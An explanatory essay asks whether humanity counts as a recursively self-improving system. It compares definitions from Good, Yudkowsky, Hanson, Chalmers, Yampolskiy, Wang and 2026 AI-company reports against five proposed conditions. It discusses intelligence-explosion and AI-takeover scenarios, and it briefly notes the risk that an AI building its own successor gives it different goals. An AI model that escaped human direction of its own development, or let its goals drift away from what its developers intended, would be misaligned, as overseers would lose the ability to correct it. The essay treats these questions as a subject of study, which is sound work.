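# Is humanity a recursively self-improving system, and what would the term have to mean?

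## The claim that humanity already improves itself recursively

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements to itself raise its ability to make further improvements. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use the phrase for a program that redesigns itself, or designs its successor, and then repeats the process with the better design. Since at least 2008 they have argued about whether it fits humanity. People invented writing, schools, science and computers, and these inventions made later ones easier. Some say this is already recursive self-improvement, and that it began thousands of years ago. Others say this leaves out the part that makes the idea interesting, because the inventors' brains stayed much the same throughout.

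*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints blog posts from the debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that published the book. In a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky described an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. He complained of people who "vigorously deny that this phenomenon is at all novel" because, they say, humanity is already self-improving. In a comment under the post, Tim Tyler identified himself as one of these people.

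Tyler gave three examples of recursive self-improvement that already happens. Animals choose their mates, so brains have influenced the evolution of later brains for a very long time. Culture carries improvements from one generation of thinkers to the next. The computer industry uses its current machines to design their replacements. Yudkowsky's post had already offered a kind of reply by distinguishing the invention of agriculture, which feeds more full-time inventors, from "directly rewriting your own source code." The distinction seems right, since even someone who argues that the two processes behave alike has to accept that there are two processes to compare. But it doesn't settle which of them should be called recursive self-improvement, or whether the difference matters.

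### Good's argument

The idea behind the quarrel goes back at least to 1959. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with describing it in that year, and Good gave it its best-known form six years later. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
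2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any human, and could design machines better than any that humans can.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

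Nearly all the risk that this argument fails comes from step 4. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010) and identified the assumption it depends on, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false because intelligence might have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation is followed by gains of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, with every generation improving on the one before, the total gain would be only about 21 percent, and there would be no intelligence explosion. With a steady 10 percent gain per generation, by contrast, the forty-ninth generation would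 pass a hundred times the starting level.

Good's argument also doesn't require any machine to change itself. Each one designs a successor, so the "self" in "self-improvement" has to mean a whole line of machines. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wrote that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. If a line of separate machines can count as one self-improving thing, humanity can't be ruled out just because no individual person has ever redesigned their own brain.

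Good's 1962 essay includes a human route to an explosion. Good's main plan was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, work up to that of a baby, educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. But if machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, Good thought the main hope would lie in "specially bred men and women". Good doesn't present schools and libraries as a route, and the essay's definition of "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science" helps to explain why. Progress at its ordinary pace can't meet that standard, although a break like the Scientific Revolution might have met it at the time.

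Biological reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously what Chalmers calls "extendible", because nobody can adjust the method slightly and reliably produce more intelligent children. Chalmers still describes humans as the clearest example of a system with the capacity to amplify intelligence in Good's way, because they may build an AI more intelligent than themselves. On this account, humanity is the starting point of the chain of increasingly intelligent systems.

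### From "seed AI" to the 2008 debate

Good's phrase named an outcome, and the vocabulary for the mechanism came largely from Yudkowsky. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to develop nanotechnology. Good's machines designed other machines, whereas a seed AI can redesign itself because it can read its own workings. Much of the later resistance to counting humanity as recursively self-improving comes from this change, since human beings cannot read their own workings.

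The wording took a few years to settle. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term "recursive self-enhancement". By 2007, a seed AI was defined as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes this definition in a list of competing terms and definitions from about sixty years.

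The phrase "recursive self-improvement" was fairly new when Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008, and Yudkowsky had done the most to spread it. They debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected an AI in one place to become far more intelligent than anything else around within weeks or hours. Most critics objected to the predicted speed, but Hanson mainly objected to the idea that the jump would happen in one place.

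Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for improving tools. It plans to keep its best improvements to itself, use them to improve its tools further, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson offered a real case as a reason for an investor to doubt this plan. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding and the team had dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

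In this view, human history is full of self-improving loops, most of which run out. Hanson counted at most three "storms" of mutual improvement in all of history with an impact large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially. Yudkowsky saw in the same history people with more or less constant brains accumulating knowledge. "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not," he wrote, so on his reading history covers the period before the important loop closes.

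### Getting better, getting better at getting better, and exploding

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing three ideas, which the example of a pianist helps to distinguish. In a question thread on the forum Less Wrong, someone asked why a self-improving computer should become very capable when humans already improve themselves recursively. They gave the example of a master pianist, who has learned how to learn and picks up a new piece far faster than a beginner.

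A hypothetical pianist illustrates three kinds of improvement. In the first, every new piece takes ten days to learn, so the repertoire grows but the rate of learning stays flat. In the second, practice also speeds up learning. The first piece cuts the time for the next by 10 percent, the second by 5 percent, the third by 2.5 percent, and so on. The pianist is getting better at learning, which is a real loop, but the time per piece never drops below about eight days. In the third, every piece cuts the time for the next by a full 10 percent, without end. The times run 10 days, 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 100 days. The number of pieces learned would therefore grow without limit before day 100, an explosion that no human pianist has ever achieved.

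People on both sides forget about the case of the eight-day pianist. A version of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *recursive self improvement* usefully separates a "linear succession of improvements" from an improving ability to improve, but then says that with such an ability each step will yield exponentially more. The gains might grow that way, but they might also level off, as with the pianist at eight days. Humanity could likewise have learned how to learn without exploding, so the lack of an explosion does not show that the loop is missing.

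Commenters in the Less Wrong thread also disagreed about what to measure. One objected that an adult master does not learn a new piece vastly faster than the same person did as a twelve-year-old prodigy, provided the piece is within the child's technique. The adult has simply learned more, the commenter argued, whereas many rounds of recursion should have produced leaps in the rate of learning. The person defending the example thought the master should be compared with a novice instead. Another commenter pointed out that an adult master can learn in days a piece that a twelve-year-old would need years of training even to attempt.

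People who disagree about whether a musician learns faster with age can all be right, because they may be measuring different things. Between the ages of twelve and forty, the time a musician takes to learn a piece already within reach may barely change, while the time to learn a very hard piece, starting from their current level, falls enormously. Whether humanity learns faster than it used to depends on the same choice of measure, and someone who doesn't state that choice can get either answer.

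### Why the answer matters

If humanity is a recursively self-improving system, then thousands of years of records show how quickly such a system speeds up, how often it stalls, and whether the gains stay with whoever made them or spread to everyone else. Someone forecasting the course of self-improving AI could start from those records, as Hanson does. But they may mislead the forecaster if humanity is not such a system, because they would then describe processes that lack the recursive loop the forecast is about.

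In a comment under the December post, Hanson said that a new thing can look unprecedented or like one more case of something familiar, depending on the abstractions one picks, so the argument has to be about which abstractions are relevant. Growth had opened up new channels for growth before, and Hanson wanted to know how similar those occasions were to an AI improving its own architecture. Yudkowsky answered that extrapolating from human technology to such an AI is like extrapolating a bird's flight to a point outside the atmosphere. The analogy assumes that the two cases differ in a way that makes the extrapolation fail, and Tyler and Hanson wanted an argument for that assumption.

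The answer for humanity would bear on only one reason for expecting rapid progress in AI. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky described recursive self-improvement as only one input into the wider question of how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. He was responding to an essay against the intelligence explosion by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. Go-playing programs had just improved extremely fast without anything like a seed AI.

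In the essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that humanity is already improving itself recursively and that the process is accelerating. Chollet also thinks humanity improves itself recursively, but says this doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky holds that an AI rewriting its own thinking would be different in kind from anything humanity has done.

None of them disputes that people have science, schools and computers, or that these help in making better ones. They disagree about what else a system has to do before the term applies. The possible requirements come down to five conditions:

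- Loop condition: the system's improvements must raise its ability to improve itself again.
- Depth condition: the improvements must reach the mechanism that does the thinking, not only what it knows or the tools it uses.
- Unit condition: one and the same system must do the improving and undergo it.
- Closure condition: the system must supply what its own improvement needs, without an outside improver.
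- Strength condition: each round of improvement must yield enough further improvement to keep the process going.

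## How recursive self-improvement has been defined

None of the main published definitions of recursive self-improvement requires all five conditions. The older ones mostly describe a program that changes itself, so they require depth and usually a single system. Since 2025, AI companies have used the term for AI that helps to produce the next AI, which is much easier to find. The difference bears on whether humanity qualifies, because people can't rewrite their own brains but do help to produce the next generation.

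### Programs that rewrite themselves

In Yudkowsky's writing from 2006 to 2008, recursive self-improvement means an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms and using the better ones for the next rewrite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sums up the idea as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on some task. A chess program that plays better after studying its losses would not qualify unless it also got better at studying them. In Yudkowsky's version, it would have to do this by rewriting the part of itself that does the studying.

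The Alignment Forum's wiki entry defines recursive self-improvement as the property of improving one's own ability to make self-improvements, without mentioning algorithms. Read literally, this covers a student who learns how to study, and probably a civilization that invents printing. Yet a version of the entry denies that human progress is recursive, on the grounds that people are still born with the same brains as fifty thousand years ago. That conclusion follows only if self-improvement must change the brain itself, a depth condition that the definition doesn't include.

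In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, the Gödel machine. This agent can rewrite any part of its own code, but only if it can first formally prove that the change is beneficial. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, groups it with brute-force methods. In principle, such a method considers every possible string of source code up to some length and picks one that it can prove to be an improvement. It will find a better program if there is one, but no real computer could finish the search. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, add that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, so it might never be able to prove that some beneficial changes are beneficial.

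*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls the Gödel machine the strictest mathematical realization of recursive self-improvement. Its definition sets strict requirements for proof and depth but hardly any for recursion, since a machine that made one useful rewrite and never found another would still meet it.

### Improvement without a ceiling

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) begins with AI researchers' half-century of failed attempts to build programs that learn and improve indefinitely. The best known of these programs, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well at first but then stalled. Some researchers had concluded that an unboundedly self-improving machine was impossible, and called the belief in one the "bootstrap fallacy".

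Hall asked whether there is some level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and called this hypothetical level "universality". Building an equal isn't enough to reach it, since people might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another just as intelligent, without either being able to keep improving forever. Greater speed isn't enough either, because a faster mind can still have a limit on how much it can improve. Hall estimated that the same human-level software would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same cost ten years later, and could then read a book in a second.

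Hall compares a universal mind to a reptile that never stops growing. The small animal eats in nibbles and the large one in gulps, but given time, the small one could eat the same food. So Hall's test is whether the improvement has a ceiling, not whether its rate rises, which is what the loop condition concerns.

Hall then applied the test to people. An individual has slow access to long-term memory, probably a limited amount of it, and a limited lifespan, and the average human mind may fall just below universality. The scientific community has none of these limits, and Hall could see no upper bound on what it might learn. Hall therefore concluded that universality is possible and that "we have at least one example". By Hall's own account, then, humanity meets this definition of self-improvement. The evidence is thin, though. Science has gone through a series of paradigm shifts without reaching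 a limit on what it can learn, but a few centuries of progress can't show that no such limit exists.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted self-changing software into three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes the code without improving it. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection, and the underlying algorithm stays the same.
- **Self-improvement**, the weak form, tunes a program to its task or surroundings. Returns diminish quickly and the basic algorithm rarely becomes more capable.
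- **Recursive self-improvement**, the strong form, requires that the system "gets better at getting better". It can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so more than once.

Yampolskiy's examples clarify the difference between the last two. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has will perform better, but to become better at improving itself, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Another example is a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. This doesn't meet Yampolskiy's standard, because he describes true recursive self-improvement as free from diminishing returns, with gains that grow over time. The pianist whose learning time levels off at eight days also fails that standard. But Yampolskiy admits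 that there may be an upper bound on the number of useful rewrites, so it isn't clear that anything could meet the standard forever.

After several complete rewrites, little of the original code may be left, and Yampolskiy wonders what "self" then refers to. One option he suggests is to let RSI stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement" and so avoid the question. On this view, the system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economics paper, goes further by treating self-improvement as an AI building a better AI, and assuming that an AI can only improve itself by employing other, specialized AIs.

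Yampolskiy's scheme also includes people. He uses "indirect" recursive self-improvement for computer scientists writing better and better AI software with better and better tools, and "direct" for a system that makes every change to itself. But in the same passage he writes that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" in the indirect case because the scientists remain unenhanced. These views are hard to reconcile, since a process that isn't self-improvement can't be an indirect form of recursive self-improvement.

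### Chalmers's method and Wang's formula

Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if someone can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. The definition does not specify who improves the method. Recursion enters only with the proportionality thesis, under which each AI in the series can extend the method again.

The most precise definition comes from Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*. It needs a finite set of programs that can generate programs, and a score for each one, where lower is better. The procedure then goes as follows:

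1. Choose any program in the set as the current program.
2. Let the current program generate a program from the set.
3. If the new program has a better score, it replaces the current one. If not, the current one stays.
4. Repeat until some stopping rule applies.

The recursion comes from the score, which is meant to measure how good a program is at producing good programs. Wang's example has four programs, with program 1 the best, and a program's score is the average number of attempts it takes to get from it to program 1. Program 2 produces program 1 on 75 percent of its attempts. On the rest it produces program 3, which is worse, so the procedure rejects it. Program 2's score is therefore 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Program 3 produces each of the four with equal probability, and its score is about 2.67, counting the cases where it goes by way of program 2. Program 4 can only produce itself or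 program 2, and its score is about 3.06. A program with a lower score isn't necessarily better at anything except leading to the best program.

Wang also simulated the procedure on random sets of up to 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) programs. The average number of attempts grew with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling added a small, roughly constant number. All hundred runs on one of the largest sets reached the best program.

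This looks like very efficient self-improvement, but the programs improved quickly because they relied on scores Wang had computed beforehand, and computing those scores took longer than checking every program to find the best one. Wang says a practical version would need scores that take less computation, and calls the problem open.

Also, no system can meet both Wang's definition and Hall's. A finite set always has a best score, so a system of Wang's kind must eventually stop improving, while Hall's universal program never stops.

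### From changing itself to building a successor

Until recently, nearly everyone who used the term was describing a hypothetical machine. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, still wrote that we are "not yet at 'self-improving AI,'" but at the stage of AI that improves "bits of the next AI", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Four months later, as FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) describes, OpenAI said that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to engineer itself. OpenAI was describing how the Codex tool sped up its research projects, so "itself" referred to much more than one program.

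Anthropic and OpenAI published their own definitions in the first days of June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI" and reports "early signs" of it in current systems. By then AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, which could count as an early sign of recursive self-improvement under OpenAI's definition, but as a trend that might lead to it under Anthropic's.

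Both companies also speak of "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests there can be a partial kind. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still choose the research directions and judge the results, and a further, "full" scenario in which AI systems build their successors and the supply of computing power largely sets the pace. In *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, OpenAI writes about progress toward recursive self-improvement and says it doesn't yet know how to reach the full version safely, but it defines neither. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes the RSI team's work as building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" the company's research. Fortune (2026) explains the idea as AI models designing and building the next generation "with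 little human intervention", which is looser than Anthropic's "fully autonomously" and stricter than OpenAI's June wording.

In the Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement more carefully, as AI facilitating its own research and development, which leads to better AI systems that can facilitate the research even more. They add in a footnote that "self" is meant in a purely structural sense, that the process refers back to itself. They would accept "recursive auto-improvement" just as readily.

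Some academic papers have also come to treat the thing that improves itself as something like a laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing feedback in the development of technology, where people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers can share the work. It reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI does most of the work with limited human direction. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the system as the AI models used for research together with everything needed to train, test and deploy their successors.

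### Successor or self

*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a question on Less Wrong, distinguishes two meanings. In the "easy" version, AI gets good enough at research to replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In the "hard" version, an AI modifies itself in a way that goes beyond changing its weights, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns. The resulting AI has exactly the same memories and goals but needs less computing power or data. The person asking wouldn't be surprised if the hard version proved impossible for neural networks.

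One commenter didn't see how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The answer was that GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy, while GPT-5 turning into something else without losing any information stored in its weights would be hard. Defining "self" by what survives the change is usable but very demanding, since people forget things and change their goals all the time and nobody concludes that they have been replaced.

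The person asking also says the distinction might matter because an AI that builds a successor risks building one with different goals, and so might have a reason to cooperate with people on preventing this. They say this danger doesn't arise in the hard version, but that is only because the definition stipulates that the goals stay the same. An AI that tried to rewrite itself in this way could still change its goals by mistake.

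Humanity does not meet the hard definition, which explicitly excludes ordinary learning, the nearest human equivalent of changing weights. Parents and teachers are closer to the easy version. They produce people who start with none of their memories and may well have different goals.

Another commenter thought the two versions were ends of a continuum, and gave the example of the coding tool Claude Code writing most of the code that improves itself. How much of the work must happen without people before this fully counts as recursive self-improvement?

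Der Spiegel (2026) quotes an expert, Yang, as saying that AI writing code for AI is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code to improve and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on how the phrase spread after Anthropic's report, similarly distinguishes agents that carry out engineers' requests from agents that manage the whole project. Both objections concern closure, meaning whether the AI can run the improvement process without people. An AI that could do so could still be improving something very shallow.

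Other researchers focus more on what the system changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a progression. First, a system improves solutions or agent designs while the rules for proposing, selecting and testing changes stay fixed. Then an agent modifies its own code. Finally, the system improves the process that generates its future modifications. The survey calls systems at the first stage "direct precursors" to recursive self-improvement, not complete instances of it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also focuses on the update process, but its definition only requires that an AI system contribute to improving the mechanisms that govern its future capabilities, and it doesn't specify how much.

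Two papers describe the self-improvement loop in ways that could be tested. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) asks, "Does the improved improver improve itself?" It separates this from whether the system acts better and whether its new procedure teaches better. A revised improver has to outperform its parent. The researchers then have the same parent revised again without the knowledge acquired from earlier repairs, to see whether that knowledge made the difference. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where the successor that a system helps to build is a more efficient improver. The next step of similar size then takes less effort, or the same resources produce a bigger step. Recursive self-improvement requires the gains to continue from one system to the next. Either test could in principle be applied to a school or a research institute,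 although it would be hard to hold a teacher's knowledge fixed.

### The definitions against the five conditions

In the table, "requires" means a process without the condition falls outside the definition. "Drops" means the wording, or an example the author accepts, allows processes without the condition. "Open" means the wording doesn't settle whether the condition is required. An asterisk marks an entry that someone could reasonably dispute.

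| Definition | Loop | Depth | Unit | Closure | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2006–2008 | requires | requires | requires | requires* | open* |
| Alignment Forum wiki | requires | open* | requires | open | open |
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, 2003 | open* | requires | requires | requires | open |
| Hall, universality | open* | drops | requires* | open | requires* |
| Chalmers, extendible method | open* | requires* | drops | open | open |
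| Yampolskiy, strong form | requires | requires | open* | open* | requires* |
| Wang | requires | requires | open* | drops* | open* |
| Less Wrong, "hard" | open* | requires | requires | open | open |
| Less Wrong, "easy" | open* | requires* | drops | requires | open |
| Anthropic | open* | requires* | drops | requires* | open |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | open* | open | drops | drops | open |
| Genewein and colleagues | requires | drops* | drops | drops | open |
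| *From Grind to Grasp* | requires | open | drops | drops | requires |

Many rows mark the loop as open because the definitions don't explicitly require one, even though recursion ought to be the point of the term. An AI could design a successor that was better at everything except designing successors, and this would fit both Anthropic's wording and the easy version from Less Wrong. The hard version requires greater efficiency, but not necessarily at self-modification. A tool that sped up AI development by a constant 20 percent forever would fit OpenAI's wording without any loop. Gödel machines can stop after one rewrite, Hall's reptile can keep nibbling, and Chalmers gets the loop from the proportionality thesis. Most of these authors would probably add the loop condition if asked, and they may already take "recursive" to imply it.

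The wiki's definition leaves open whether depth is required, although the entry later excludes humans for lacking it. Definitions that involve successors are harder to classify. When one model trains another, the first model's thinking stays the same and the change appears in the second, so the depth condition is met only if the two count as stages of one thing. The same is true of Good's line of machines. Genewein and colleagues drop the condition because they also count reusable products of thought, such as papers, proofs, software tools and notes. Training on these products does change the next model's weights, but they include notes and stored documents that a model can look up with its weights unchanged.

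The entries under "unit" are disputed for different reasons. Hall wants something that improves itself, but accepts a community of scientists, many of whom will die before the improvement they contributed to brings any benefit. Under Yampolskiy's definition, the original code may disappear entirely. In Wang's procedure, the current program also disappears, and the only part of the "system" that lasts is the position that successive programs occupy.

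Closure is difficult to judge because every machine depends on something outside it. Yudkowsky's AI rewrites itself but runs on hardware that people built, and Anthropic qualifies its condition of full autonomy with "given enough compute". No definition in the table clearly requires a system to make its own chips and electricity, so the entries for closure cover only whether the improver can be outside the system. Yampolskiy excludes an outside improver from the direct form but not from the indirect form. Wang's programs generate their own replacements but need a score from outside to judge them, which seems enough to count as outside help.

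The definitions differ in how strong the self-improvement must be. Yudkowsky's mathematical account of the feedback led him to expect an explosion, and Hanson disputed this, but both were arguing about what such a system would do. An AI that rewrote itself and then stopped improving would still count as self-rewriting. Yampolskiy includes lasting returns in his definition but doubts whether they can last. Hall requires improvement to continue without limit but doesn't specify how fast. Wang's set is finite, so the process must end, though it may be quick until then.

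### If a model can count, can a generation?

OpenAI's wording of June 2026 requires none of the five conditions. It fits what people at AI companies were seeing every day more easily than the other wordings do, which probably explains its appeal. But the definition becomes awkwardly broad if it is extended from AI to any X whose development is accelerated by X. Computers have accelerated the development of computers for decades, as Tyler pointed out in 2008, and educated people accelerate the development of other educated people by doing most of the teaching.

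If a model that helps train a different model takes part in recursive self-improvement, then a generation that teaches the next one seems to do so too. Each helps produce a separate successor that may become more capable than its predecessor and can then help produce another. Restricting the term to AI would avoid this conclusion only by definition, and wouldn't give a reason to expect the two processes to behave differently.

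Genewein and colleagues come close to accepting the parallel. They divide recursive self-improvement in AI into three kinds and match each with a process that made humans more capable:

- *Genetic* improvement changes the code and hardware designs of AI systems, as evolution changes human genes.
- *Memetic* improvement works through reusable products of thought, as human culture works through textbooks, tools and theories.
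- *Cooperative* improvement works through specialization, which frees resources for further specialization. Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity, they note, if Einstein had had to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the right books to hand.

They think that culture and cooperation account for most of the change in recent human history, because human genes change slowly. They don't call humanity a recursively self-improving system, but humanity already does two of their three kinds of recursive self-improvement, so excluding it would require a further condition.

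The best reply is that copying and retraining a model differ from teaching a person. A company can copy a trained model exactly, any number of times, while a teacher has to start again with every pupil and can pass on only part of what they know. Whoever retrains a model can also choose its architecture, data and learning procedure, but a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. The strongest support for this reply comes from Genewein and colleagues, who note that AI systems, unlike humans, have "fine-grained and rapid access to modifying their genetic setup". They expect that genetic improvement could therefore matter far more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

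The half of this reply about copying is the weaker one. The standard example of the easy version is one model training another from scratch, which doesn't involve copying the first model. Printing also makes exact copies of a textbook, though not of the person who wrote it. Copying explains why improvements might spread faster among AI systems, but none of the definitions in the table specifies how fast improvements have to spread.

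Retraining is a better dividing line, because it gives the improver control over how the learner learns. But this is the depth condition again, and it also excludes some AI cases. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games, and Genewein and colleagues count the principle behind it as recursive improvement although its "genetic" setup stayed fixed. They also count useful notes that a model leaves for later models. Someone who excludes schools because teachers can't redesign their pupils' brains must also exclude these cases, along with some of what AI companies now present as early signs of recursive self-improvement.

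## Improving knowledge versus improving the thinking mechanism

The best-known argument against counting humanity concerns depth. Yudkowsky set it out in the 2008 debate, starting from what has to happen before anyone can design a bridge. Natural selection has to produce human brains. People with those brains have to develop science and use it to learn how gravity works and how much weight steel can support. Only then can an engineer apply this knowledge to the bridge. Yudkowsky sorted the steps into five levels, which also fit an AI whose task is to write a better memory algorithm:

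| Level | A person designing a bridge | An AI improving its own memory |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: whatever builds the thinking mechanism | Natural selection | Human programmers at first, later the AI itself |
| Cognitive: the thinking mechanism | Neural circuitry | The AI's algorithms, including its memory algorithm, X |
| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Science and mathematics | How to solve programming problems |
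| Knowledge | Gravity, the strength of steel | What the AI knows about memory algorithms |
| Object: the task itself | The bridge | Writing something better than X |

Changes nearer the top of the table have wider effects. A better design helps with one bridge, a better theory of steel helps with all of them, and a better brain might help with theories about anything. Yudkowsky admits that the boundaries between the levels are "semi-arbitrary".

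To the AI, writing something better than X is like any other programming task, done with the knowledge and algorithms it already has. But it can then install the new algorithm in itself. Work at the bottom of the table has then changed the mechanism near the top, and the AI does all its later thinking with a better memory, including its thinking about how to improve that memory further. The engineer learns something from building the bridge, but their brain still learns the way it did before.

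### The constant-brain argument

Yudkowsky also gave a compact version of the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). With its steps written out, and its conclusion applied to humanity as a whole, it goes like this:

1. Human brains work in much the same way as they did ten thousand years ago.
2. Language, science and other inventions have changed what people do with their brains, but not how the brains work.
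3. A system closes the loop only if it rewrites its own cognitive level.
4. So humanity has not closed the loop, and is not a recursively self-improving system.

Yudkowsky compares human progress with evolution. A few innovations, such as sexual reproduction, made evolution faster, but it still worked by random mutation and selection, without foresight. Language and science likewise made people much better at finding things out, but left them with the same cortex and slow neurons.

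The claim about ten thousand years is fairly safe if it only means that brains haven't changed much. The economic historian Gregory Clark has suggested that some populations evolved more patient and industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky replied that even if Clark is right, such changes only adjust a few settings and are nothing like the gap between a chimpanzee and a human.

Tyler pointed out that mate choice shapes later brains. Yudkowsky answered by imagining a cavewoman who falls in love with a man because of a slight mutation in his visual cortex, which is useless by itself, because she foresees the useful mutations it will make possible. Nobody chooses a partner this way, so mate choice adds selection pressure without adding foresight. That seems right, but mate choice does change the thinking mechanism. If it still doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, the reason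 must be that nobody was aiming at a better brain, and the depth condition doesn't require such an aim.

Yudkowsky concedes that human knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He puts the multiplication factor, k, above 1, so that each advance leads on average to more than one further advance. Science and professional specialization then changed how fast the process grew. Yudkowsky has also written that people's improvements to themselves "improve our ability to improve", though only to a limited extent. By this account, humanity already meets the loop condition and, at least for knowledge, seems to meet the strength condition too. The constant-brain argument can therefore exclude humanity only on the depth condition.

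### Hanson's question

Hanson had already asked why depth should matter so much. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Hanson pointed out that many important innovations let people change something they previously had to accept as it was. Plant breeding, for example, did this for crops. Each new thing people can usefully change makes it easier to improve the others. The design of minds would be one more such thing, perhaps a very important one. Hanson asked why the name "recursive" should be reserved "only for changes to our mental architecture".

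Yudkowsky replied a few days later, arguing in part that narrow terms are useful. He also suspected that some people apply "recursive self-improvement" to humanity because it sounds like a compliment. He is probably right about some of them, but Hanson's question doesn't depend on the term being flattering.

Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate the cognitive level because they can't see it. Someone who solves a problem notices the facts and methods they used, but not the brain circuits that used them. He suggests looking at a chimpanzee to see what those circuits contribute. A human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Yudkowsky's other example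 is older AI programs, into which programmers typed large numbers of facts. The facts did almost nothing without algorithms that could use them.

Both examples show that knowledge is useless to something without a suitable thinking mechanism. They don't show that improving a mechanism already as good as a human brain does more than improving its knowledge.

Yudkowsky argued from the record of human evolution that, at least up to the human level, the search for better brain designs had not run into diminishing returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If brains became harder and harder to improve, the later step should have been much slower.

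One commenter replied that intelligence might have grown quickly because conditions happened to favour it for a while. Only a species in which this happened could discuss it, so its own history is a biased sample. Another asked whether evolution had found better designs or had just kept adding brain tissue because its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These are good objections, and they make the fossil record weak evidence about what a mind could gain by redesigning itself.

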